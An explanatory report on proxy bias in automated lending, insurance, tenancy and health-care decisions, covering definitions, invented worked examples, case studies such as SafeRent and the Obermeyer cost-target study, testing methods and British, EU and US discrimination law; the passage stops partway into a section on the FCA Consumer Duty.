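# Proxy bias in automated customer decisions: testing and overseeing fairness across groups, channels and settings

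## What proxy bias is and what has to be checked

Proxy bias is a form of unfairness in automated decisions. It arises when a system has no record of a person's race, sex, disability or other protected characteristic (a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment) but uses data correlated with it, such as a postcode or credit history. Firms and public bodies use AI to decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a tenancy or a benefit, and on what terms, so the consequences can be serious. Lenders and insurers have looked for proxy bias the longest, and much of the documented practice comes from them.

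In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays part of the rent), applied for a flat in Massachusetts. She learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The refusal was based on a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. Louis sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

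Louis and another Black applicant, Monica Douglas, sued. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), they alleged that the score relied on credit history and on debts unrelated to renting, which count disproportionately against Black and Hispanic applicants, and ignored the voucher, which makes a tenant more likely to pay. Their case did not depend on SafeRent knowing anyone's race. The court let the claim go forward in July 2023. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault, so no court ruled on whether the score discriminated.

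An investigator would want to know more than whether race was an input. They would ask which records fed the score, and how those records differ between Black and white applicants with equally good rent histories. They would also ask what SafeRent built the score to predict, who chose the pass mark, and whether anyone at the management company could read two landlords' references and change the decision. They would want to know how many people from each group applied, how many got a flat, and whether the rejection email told applicants enough to spot a mistake.

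### The parts of a decision

A *model* is a formula or program that turns data about a person into a prediction. In supervised machine learning, the main kind used in finance, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a program finds the patterns associated with each outcome. The *score* is the number the model produces for a new applicant, such as an estimated probability that she will repay. The *threshold* is the cut-off the firm applies to the score. The *decision* is what the customer gets: an approval, a refusal, a price, a credit limit or a referral to a member of staff.

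A model *f* turns an applicant's data *x* into a score *s* = *f*(*x*), and the simplest rule approves the applicant when *s* is at least the threshold *t*. Training produces only *f*; people at the firm choose *t*, usually based on how much loss they will accept. The same model with a different *t* will refuse different people. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a staff discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, lists thresholds and automatic rejection rules among the sources of discrimination. Such a rule can affect some populations very differently from others without anyone having considered the difference.

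Much of what happens to an applicant happens outside the model. Somebody decides which questions the form asks and which outside records to buy. An identity check may turn people away before the model scores them. Afterwards, staff may confirm or reverse the result, a letter goes out, and the customer may or may not find a way to object. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) argue for examining all of this, including the institution, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They add that the teams who build and deploy AI often have inaccurate expectations of what human oversight can accomplish.

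The SafeRent dispute bears them out. SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company could not be liable because it only scored applicants and left landlords to accept or refuse them. The management company had already told Louis that it could not override the screening. Together, the two positions imply that nobody made the decision. The judge rejected SafeRent's argument at that stage of the case. The property manager who showed Louis the flat saw no reason why she would have trouble renting it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. One of Louis's lawyers said that even landlords did not know in detail how the score worked.

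Giving staff more discretion doesn't guarantee fairness either. *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), distinguishes bias in a prediction from bias in the final decision. It cites work on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which human overrides of an algorithm widened the gap between Black and white defendants' chances of release. Chhun and his co-authors also worry about the opposite failure, in which staff trust the system so much that their review becomes a formality. Checking only the model would miss both problems.

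### Three things called a proxy

People who work on fairness use the word "proxy" for three different things, and confusing them leads to the wrong repair.

A *proxy variable* is an input that carries information about a characteristic the system is not given. Chhun and colleagues give postcode, type of telephone and spending habits as examples of data that can correlate strongly with ethnic origin. A lender may include a postcode because it helps to predict default, and so bring in information about ethnicity without intending to.

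A *target* is what the model learns to predict, and it is often a stand-in too. A landlord wants to know whether a tenant will pay the rent next year. No file holds that fact, so developers train the model on a recorded event instead, perhaps an eviction filing or a missed payment. If that event tracks rent payment less closely for one group than for another, the model can predict the event accurately and still misjudge who will pay the rent. Louis complained of a similar gap, because the system had data on her credit-card arrears but not on her record of always paying her rent. Her credit record was an input, but a developer who trained a model to predict credit arrears and then used it to choose tenants would build the same gap into the target.

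The research literature treats these two problems separately. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) repeats a list from a founding article by Barocas and Selbst of five ways in which an AI decision can discriminate unintentionally, with the definition of the target and the choice of proxies as separate entries. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats label bias (distortion in the recorded outcomes a model learns from) and proxies as different kinds of data bias. Each problem needs its own fix, because deleting a postcode doesn't correct a badly chosen target, and the postcode still acts as a proxy after the target is improved.

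The term "proxy" is also used in testing. A firm with no record of its customers' ethnicity cannot directly compare how ethnic groups fare, so an analyst may estimate group membership from other data. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues use "proxied" in this sense, for a characteristic that a probabilistic model predicts from data such as a person's name. The estimate is made for the test and should not be used in the decision. A surname can therefore be a proxy variable if the lending model uses it, or an input to a fairness check if only the analyst uses it.

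### Disparity, bias and discrimination

The word "bias" causes at least as much confusion. Engineers often use it to mean a systematic error in a statistic. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) warns lawyers that some bias in an AI system is harmless and some is even necessary. The FCA researchers, by contrast, define bias as an *unjustified* difference between groups, so calling a difference "bias" in their sense already means judging it unjustified.

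The ACPR paper offers a cleaner arrangement, with three levels:

- A **disparity** is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. It is a statistical observation and nothing more. A loan model that uses income will produce different scores for groups with different incomes.
- A **bias** is a disparity that departs from a stated standard. The standard is often accuracy (the model makes more errors for one group), but it can be quality of service, as when a chatbot understands some customers less well than others.
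- **Discrimination** is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm, the rights at stake and the law.

In Louis's case, lower average scores for Black and Hispanic applicants would be a disparity. If those applicants also paid their rent more reliably than their scores implied, the score would be biased when judged by its accuracy. The court would have had to decide whether that amounted to discrimination, but the parties settled first.

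This scheme is useful because it separates measuring from judging, which are usually jobs for different people. The middle level is less technical than it looks, because somebody has to choose the standard. According to the paper, researchers traditionally contrast two standards, the world as it is and the world as it should be. A model that reproduces default rates shaped by decades of unequal access to credit meets a standard of accuracy, but could fail one based on what those rates would have been with equal access. Customers therefore learn very little from a firm's report of "no bias" unless the firm names its standard.

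The law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, known in the United States as disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, which Louis alleged, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

Chhun and colleagues retell two examples from the European Commission that show why justification is central to that definition. Men on average drive cars with more powerful engines and are taller, so engine size and height are both proxies for sex. A motor insurer may still price by engine size, because it bears directly on risk, but not by the driver's height, which has no objective connection with risk. Finding a proxy variable is therefore a reason to check whether its use is justified, and many proxies will pass that check.

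### What a check has to cover

A *customer group* is a set of customers who share a protected characteristic, a vulnerability, or a combination of these. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. Vulnerability, as the FCA defines it, is broader and has four drivers: health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial shocks, and low capability, which includes weak literacy or digital skills. Combinations need their own check because a system can treat women and an ethnic minority each acceptably on average and still treat women in that minority badly.

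A *channel* is the route by which a customer reaches the decision, such as an app, a website, a telephone line, a chatbot, a branch or a broker. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a medical diagnosis system that a health service offers through a smartphone app. The service favours younger, richer and more digitally confident patients. Even if the diagnoses were equally good for everyone who received one, other patients would still be at a disadvantage because they are less able to reach the system.

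A *setting* is the circumstances in which an organisation uses the system: the place, product, population, period and purpose. A score that works acceptably for one population may not work for another. The SafeRent settlement restricts use by population, barring SafeRent from including its score in reports on applicants who use a housing voucher.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, distinguishes four ways a group can lose out: an unequal share of jobs, credit or services; worse service; design that excludes disabled people; and disadvantages that compound for people who belong to more than one such group. No single test detects all four, and the test developers most readily run detects the fewest.

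A *performance test* checks how well a model predicts its chosen target on held-out data, meaning past cases that developers kept back from training. An *outcome test* checks what customers in each group actually receive from the whole process. Leslie and colleagues similarly distinguish an output, which is the system's immediate prediction, from an outcome, such as the treatment a patient receives after a clinician has followed or ignored that prediction.

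An invented example shows how far the results of a performance test and an outcome test can differ. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan. The identity check wrongly stops 100 applicants from A and 20 from B. The model scores the rest with equal accuracy for both groups and approves 60% of each, which is 540 people from A and 588 from B. Staff then review the model's refusals and reverse 5% of them for A and 10% for B, perhaps because customers in B more often know how to complain. This brings the totals to 558 approvals for A and 627 for B. An outcome test would detect this gap of about seven percentage points, but a performance test of the model would not, because the gap comes from the identity check and the staff reviews.

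Even an outcome test can miss harm to individuals, because it compares group averages. Schwartz and colleagues point out that US disability law is often concerned with "screen out", where an individual fails an assessment because of a disability and loses an opportunity as a result. This can happen even when disabled and non-disabled people get equal results as groups, so a blind applicant who cannot complete a photo check still needs an alternative.

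Leaving a protected characteristic out of the data, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", addresses direct discrimination but does little about indirect discrimination, because a modern model can reconstruct the characteristic from the remaining data. It also leaves the firm without the records it would need to detect the problem. For a long time many firms thought this approach would spare them most of the work of checking for proxy bias, because a lender that does not know an applicant's ethnicity seems unable to hold it against her, and an auditor can confirm the omission by reading a list of inputs.

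The firm first examines the system's inputs and target, looking for proxy variables and asking what each one contributes. It then settles which legal standard applies, because that determines which groups it must compare and what counts as a justification. If it has no record of customers' groups, it has to estimate them before it can compare outcomes. It compares outcomes across groups, then repeats the comparison for each channel and setting. It separately checks whether disabled and other excluded customers can complete the process, and whether the reasons it gives for refusals are accurate and understandable. The firm needs the results of these checks before it can correct the system, and it has to keep checking afterwards because customers, staff and data change once the system is in use.

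## How proxy variables produce unfair outcomes, and how to find them

A postcode can divide two groups even when a lender has no record of who belongs to which. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. Members of A repay 90% of the time and members of B 80%, wherever they live. Most of A lives in the north of the city and most of B in the south. The lender's model uses only the applicant's area.

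| Area | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Applicants who would repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 360 + 80 = 440 | 88% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 90 + 320 = 410 | 82% |

The lender requires an estimated repayment rate of at least 85%, so it approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It lends to 400 of the 500 applicants in group A (80%) and 100 of the 500 in group B (20%). The model would pass a performance test, because it predicts that 88% of northern applicants will repay and 88% do.

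Yet area has no effect on repayment. In both the north and the south, members of A repay at a rate of 90% and members of B at 80%. The six-point difference between the areas comes entirely from the mix of applicants. A makes up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south, and that difference of 60 percentage points, multiplied by the ten-point gap between the groups, gives six points. If the lender knew an applicant's group, also knowing the area would not improve its prediction.

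Being a good risk does not help a member of B get a loan either. Of the 400 members of B who would repay, 80 live in the north and get a loan, which is 20%. Of the 100 who would default, 20 live in the north and get a loan, which is also 20%. In A, 40 of the 50 members who would default get a loan, which is 80%. A member of A who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan as a member of B who would repay.

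Most real variables carry some information of their own. Suppose instead that the largest employer in the south has closed, making people there four percentage points less likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Repayment rates are then 90% in the north and 86% in the south for group A, and 84% and 80% for group B. The areas now differ by 7.6 points, of which 4 come from the closure and 3.6 from the mix of groups. A model that uses only area cannot separate these two effects.

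### Combinations of harmless-looking inputs

Two inputs together can reveal a person's group even when neither does so alone. Suppose groups A and B are each split evenly between north and south, and evenly between renters and owners. Knowing only a person's region, or only whether they rent or own, doesn't help predict their group. But if every member of A is a northern renter or a southern owner, and every member of B is a northern owner or a southern renter, knowing both facts is enough to identify each person's group.

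Real data are rarely so neat, and more often several weak clues together reveal a person's group. If nine yes-or-no inputs each match the group 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of them will match it about 90% of the time. If the groups repay at different rates, any combination of inputs that identifies a group will also help to predict repayment, so a model will learn to use it during training without anyone programming it to.

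Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues cite American research by Fuster and others (2022), in which more complex credit-scoring models disadvantaged minority borrowers. This happened partly because the models inferred race and partly because they measured individual risk more accurately. If a disparity grows after a firm adopts a more powerful model, the firm therefore cannot tell from the disparity alone which of these caused the increase.

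A simple rule can have the same effect without any prediction. When Amazon introduced same-day delivery in American cities, it chose postal areas with many members of Prime, its subscription service. Majority-Black neighbourhoods had fewer members, so the company was less likely to choose them, and Prime customers there paid the same price for a worse service. The FCA researchers also imagine a bank deciding which cash machines to remove. If it chooses those where the least money is withdrawn, it will tend to remove machines used by people who budget in cash and take out small sums, many of them poor, elderly or disabled. Counting withdrawals or users instead would still identify underused machines, but would disadvantage these people less.

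### Copying past decisions

Sometimes the pattern in the data comes from the decisions of the firm's own staff. Suppose groups A and B repay equally well, but the lender's underwriters (the staff who decide on applications) used to approve 90% of A and 60% of B. A new model trained to reproduce their decisions from area alone will learn past approval rates of 84% in the north and 66% in the south. It will therefore favour the north, although area has nothing to do with repayment and the underwriters may never have looked at it.

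In a 2025 settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student lender, had designed a model at least in part to replicate its underwriters' earlier decisions. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, underwriters could override Earnest's previous model until 2018, although written policy required senior approval for exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no rule for weighing them. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest denies the allegations.

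Training a model on repayment instead of approval avoids copying the underwriters' decisions, but those decisions still shape the data. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. A group that it mostly refused in the past will have few recorded outcomes, so there will be little data for predicting which of its members are good risks.

### Predicting the wrong thing: health cost and health need

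The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the model behind one of these scores, with access that outside researchers rarely get. Its data, from a large academic hospital, include the model's scores, inputs and target, as well as the patients' health records.

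The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients, and tests for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia also showed they were in worse health. A simulation then replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically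 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

However, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The disparity arose because Black patients received less treatment than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients' need for care.

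To check that the target was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Black share of top-ranked patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
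| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible for a programme meant to help ill people and save money, and the models performed similarly by ordinary measures. But changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

Review by doctors did little to change the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

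The researchers took the results to the model's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the model's target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target is still imperfect because people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses.

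### Area pricing in British car insurance

British car insurers have used postcodes to set prices for years. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported on 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. Among them, people of colour paid on average £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, and the difference remained after the charity allowed for gender, age and income.

The charity also commissioned 649 mystery shops, in which researchers requested quotes for six invented customers across eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 higher where people of colour made up more than half the population. People of every ethnicity in those postcodes faced the higher prices, but the charity estimated that 26% of people of colour in England lived in such areas, compared with 2% of white people. It found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain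 the difference. Eight postcodes is a small sample for a national estimate, and the first study covered only people in debt.

The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity. Its director James Dalton said in LBC's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode, and alike in other respects, would pay the same premium. He also pointed out that Citizens Advice had called its own research exploratory. His argument about postcodes answers a charge of direct discrimination, but not the charge of indirect discrimination that Citizens Advice later made. The invented lender also treats everyone in an area identically, yet it approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

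The FCA had the insurers' records of risk, which the charity lacked. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with over half the market. Insurers hold no data on ethnicity, so the researchers used the census to find the share of minority ethnic residents in each neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They estimated how premiums changed with that share after allowing for the customer's age, the type of policy, whether the area was urban, and the insurer's own forecast of what it would pay in claims. Croucher (2025) reported the results that December in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*.

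The adjustment removed most of the difference. In Luton, where 43% of residents come from minority ethnic backgrounds and the average premium was £627, the gap fell from almost £300 to £28. The unexplained part was £13 of £543 in Bradford and £4 of £356 in Ipswich. Reynolds, writing as the FCA's director of competition in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, said "we don’t – and probably can’t – know" what causes this remainder. He suggested motoring convictions, the way insurers share out fixed costs, and uncertainty in their estimates as possible explanations.

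Adjusting for insurers' forecasts when judging their prices would hide an overcharge if the forecasts were too high in minority areas. Barakov and colleagues checked this by comparing the forecasts with actual claims. The forecasts were too high by roughly the same amount across most areas, and by slightly more in the tenth of areas with the largest minority populations, mainly because of outliers. The researchers could not repeat the full analysis using actual claims because 53% of the values were missing or zero. The comparison is fairly good evidence against a large overcharge, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

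The FCA's finding is much weaker evidence on whether area stands in for ethnicity. If the invented lender charged each area according to its expected losses, 12% in the north and 18% in the south, its prices would match its forecasts exactly and leave no unexplained difference, even though area predicts nothing within either group. To rule this out, the FCA would have needed to know individual drivers' ethnicity and compare the claims of drivers from the same group in different areas. In car insurance, though, there are good reasons to expect area to matter by itself, because heavy traffic and theft affect every driver who lives in an area.

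Researchers without claims data continue to find price differences they cannot explain. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes a University of Bristol study that collected over 1,000 quotes for the same 40-year-old woman with the same hatchback, changing only her address. Drivers in more deprived areas paid 15 to 20% more, a difference the researchers could not link directly to the risk factors they tested. This method can show that location affects the price, but not whether the insurer expects to pay more claims in more deprived areas.

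### School default rates at Earnest

Earnest also faced a complaint about one input to its student loan refinancing model, the Cohort Default Rate. This US Department of Education figure gives the average rate at which borrowers linked to a particular college default. An applicant's college therefore affected their score, and applicants with higher scores received better interest rates. Earnest stopped using the figure in September 2017.

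The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied breaking the law, paid $2.5 million, and agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in future. No court ruled on the allegation, and the settlement gives no figure for the disparity.

Lenders have a reasonable case for considering a college's default rate, since it could reflect how well the college's degrees lead to jobs. But using it means judging an applicant by other students' debts, when someone refinancing a loan will usually have an income and a repayment record of their own. Comparing applicants of the same race with similar finances would help settle the matter by showing whether those from high-default colleges default more often.

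The settlement contains no such comparison. According to the office, Earnest's staff chose variables and weights they thought likely to predict default, without a firm procedure for checking whether they did. The office also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. A lender in this position cannot defend the variable with evidence, even if it is a good one.

### Four ways to look for a proxy

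Most lenders start by reading the list of inputs. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders do this. Reviewers ask whether an input is a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one, and whether it is intuitively connected to creditworthiness. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists, where red inputs are forbidden and yellow ones need more analysis.

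In the invented example, a reviewer would probably put area on the yellow list, because neighbourhoods differ in who lives there but the local economy could plausibly affect repayment. The reviewer can flag area as a possible proxy but can't tell from the review alone whether it acts as one. This kind of review also misses combinations of inputs, and a reviewer may approve an input because the reason for using it sounds persuasive, as it does for a college's default rate.

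The review also needs to cover rules outside the model. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before assessing whether they could repay. A written procedure is not enough on its own. Earnest's policy required a certificate that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the Attorney General's Office alleges that the compliance officer never received one.

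#### Predicting group from the inputs

An analyst can measure how much the inputs reveal about group membership by training a second model to predict it from them. This requires a test sample with each person's known or estimated group. In the example, guessing A for every northerner and B for every southerner is right for 800 people out of 1,000, compared with 500 for a coin toss. The test also detects inputs that reveal group only in combination. In the renters and owners case, neither input correlates with group, but a model given both would be right every time.

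Accuracy can mislead when one group is small. If B made up 5% of applicants, a model that always guessed A would be right 95% of the time without being able to tell the groups apart. A better measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a random member of B a higher chance of belonging to B than it gives a random member of A, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and area gives 0.8 in the example.

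This test cannot show whether the lending model uses the information. A lender might hold a customer's area on file and give it no weight. A more common problem is that most rich sets of financial data predict group membership to some degree, so a lender that rejected all of them would have little data left for making lending decisions.

#### Testing within groups

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a more thorough method in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The analyst fits a model that includes group membership alongside the other inputs, so each input's estimated effect reflects only what it predicts among people of the same group. In the example, the effect of area falls from six points to zero. In the version with the closed employer, it falls from 7.6 points to four. Each drop is the part of area's apparent effect that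 came from the mix of groups.

Pope and Sydnor then use this model to score applicants, but give everyone the average value for group membership. In the original example, every applicant would get a score of 85%, which correctly reflects how little the lender knows about any of them. To do better, the lender would have to find an input that distinguishes good risks from bad ones.

This method works only if the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. In the hospital case, past insurance claims would still predict cost among both Black and white patients, so the inputs would pass even though cost is the wrong target. The method also uses data only from people who got loans. A single average can hide an input that works well for one group and badly for another, so the analyst should examine each group separately. American research by Blattner and Nelson (2021), cited in the FCA's literature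 review, found that credit scores were noisier estimates of default risk for minority applicants, who more often have short credit histories or none.

Restrictions on who can see data within a firm also make this check harder. Black and colleagues found that many lenders keep data on race and ethnicity from the people who build models, because they fear a claim of disparate treatment. At such a firm, the separate testing team has to run the check, and the developers may not be allowed to see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it.

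#### Combining association and influence

In *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Anupam Datta and colleagues address the problem of unused information by looking for components of a model's calculation that are strongly associated with a protected characteristic and also influence the result. A component can be one input or an intermediate value calculated from several. To measure influence, the analyst replaces the component's value with one drawn at random and counts how often the decision changes.

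In the example, area fails both parts of the test. Knowing an applicant's area removes about 28% of the uncertainty (in the information-theory sense) about their group, and assigning areas at random changes the decision half the time. If the lender held area on file but ignored it, area would have no influence on the decision and would pass the test. The test can also find a combination such as area and home ownership, provided that the model joins the two in an identifiable step.

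Someone still has to decide how much association and influence is too much. The analyst also needs access to the model's internal workings, and a large model may spread information about a group across many small components that each fall below the limits. Most importantly, the test does not measure whether using a proxy is justified. Area gets the same results in the version where it has a real effect on repayment, because of the closed employer, and the version where it has none. Datta and his co-authors leave people to judge whether each use the test finds is acceptable.

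Practice lags behind these methods. Most of the lenders' staff who told Black and her co-authors how they reduce disparities relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one input at a time and retraining the model. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works. It fails when the remaining inputs together still reveal a person's group. Removing one of the nine weak clues, for example, only lowers the accuracy of identifying a person's group from 90% to about 87%.

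### When is a proxy wrongful?

Lawyers, insurers and campaigners disagree about when a firm should stop using a proxy it has found. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz offer a demanding standard in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They count it as proxy discrimination when a neutral variable is useful to a firm at least partly because it correlates with a protected group, even if the firm doesn't intend this or know about it. They expect AI to discriminate this way routinely wherever group membership helps predict an outcome and the firm lacks better data on why.

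This standard closely matches the test of prediction within groups. The invented lender's use of area is wrongful because area is useful only through its correlation with group. With the closed employer, 4 of the 7.6 points are legitimate, so the lender could keep the variable if it removed the other 3.6 points from its effect.

The usual defence is that the variable reflects real risk. A lawyer at one American lender told Black and colleagues that the firm applies this defence by comparing the default rates its model predicts for each group with that group's past rates. If the model doesn't widen the difference between groups, the firm considers the fair lending risk low.

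The invented lender would pass this check easily, which shows why correct group averages are a poor defence of a decision about an individual. Its model predicts that 86.8% of A and 83.2% of B will repay, while the true figures are 90% and 80%. The predicted gap is much smaller than the real one, but the lender still refuses four in five members of B because of a variable that gives no information about them.

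A better argument for allowing proxies is that removing them changes who pays. Chhun and colleagues explain that competition pushes insurers to sort customers by risk, because an insurer that charges everyone the same loses its safer customers to rivals that charge them less. Giving up a predictive variable also raises the price for other customers. European insurers had to stop pricing by sex in December 2012, after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that accurate statistics did not justify it, and the change redistributed costs among policyholders. The court accepted that result for sex itself, but it is harder to accept for every variable that correlates with sex, such as engine size.

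Some critics would go further than Prince and Schwarcz, because a variable can predict losses within every group and still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination. The FCA's literature review mentions historical research on British landlords who avoided certain areas, which could have made the places where minority ethnic people tend to live riskier in the long run. If crime is higher there today, every resident's car is more likely to be stolen, so area will predict losses within every group. Minority drivers will still pay the higher premium more often, even though they did nothing to create the risk.

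The disagreement is partly about whether a variable has to reflect the applicant's own circumstances or just the average loss among people who share it. A firm can narrow this disagreement by collecting more direct evidence. An applicant's record of paying rent, or the place where a driver keeps the car overnight, is easier to defend than a district average, but both can also correlate with group membership and need the same tests.

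Better evidence won't help where the direct measure also shows a higher risk. The debate over car insurance has roughly reached this point. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes a letter, published by a parliamentary committee in July 2026, in which Citizens Advice accepts the FCA's finding that the pricing of risk largely explains the differences. The charity was disappointed that nobody had gone on to explore ways to support people who face higher costs. Reynolds had argued that lowering premiums in these areas would require reducing the cost of claims, which insurers cannot do without help from government and others.

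## What the law and regulators require in Britain, the European Union and the United States

In July 2026 the US consumer credit regulator stopped treating unintended disparities in lending as a breach of federal credit law. Britain and the European Union still require firms to justify them. A lender that uses postcodes in the same model everywhere could therefore have to justify the resulting disparities in Britain and the EU, but not under federal credit law in the United States.

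A firm's duties depend on several facts about the decision. The customer's location usually determines which country's law applies. The product matters because American law treats a mortgage differently from a car loan, and the EU's AI Act covers life insurance pricing but not car insurance. The protected characteristic also matters because the EU's main equality directives on services cover race and sex but not age. British public bodies have a duty that private firms do not, and some data protection rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Several laws usually apply at once, and each requires different evidence.

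### Indirect discrimination under the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone in England, Wales or Scotland who provides a service to the public, including lenders and insurers. Under section 19, a claimant has to identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the firm applies to everyone, and show that it puts both her and others who share her protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. She does not have to show that the firm intended any harm. The firm then has to show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

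A claimant does not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. The UK Supreme Court settled this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Black, minority ethnic and older candidates passed less often, and nobody knew why. The court held that the difference in results was enough to require a justification. Developers often can't explain why a machine-learning model disadvantages a group, but after *Essop* a firm can't use that as a defence.

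Reducing bad debt is a legitimate aim for a lender. Proportionality is harder to show, because a court will ask whether the practice serves that aim and whether something less harmful would serve it as well. The most useful evidence is Pope and Sydnor's proposed comparison within groups. If area does not predict bad debt among people of the same ethnicity, a court is unlikely to accept its use as proportionate.

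The law is stricter still on a proxy that matches a protected characteristic exactly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had meant only to help pensioners. Firms generally cannot justify direct discrimination. A combination of inputs that identifies every customer's group could in principle fall under the same rule, which gives firms another reason to test inputs together.

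There are exceptions for some characteristics. A financial firm may use age to assess risk, for example, if it relies on relevant information from a source it can reasonably trust.

Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must also consider how their decisions will affect equality, without waiting for a complaint. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to live facial recognition software in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The court ruled against the force without finding that the software was biased. A council that buys a benefits model should expect a court to ask how it checked the model for bias, and a supplier's claim of confidentiality will not excuse a failure to check.

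A private customer faces a practical obstacle because she can see her own refusal but not the two groups' approval rates. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSCP final report on financial services firms’ personal data use* (2023) describes research by the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests. The Panel found strong anecdotal evidence of bias, but outsiders could rarely prove that an algorithm had caused it. The Panel asked the FCA to investigate in *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data*, arguing that only the regulator could demand the necessary data from firms.

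### The FCA's Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a firm without a claimant. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor what customers experience and look for groups that do worse than others.

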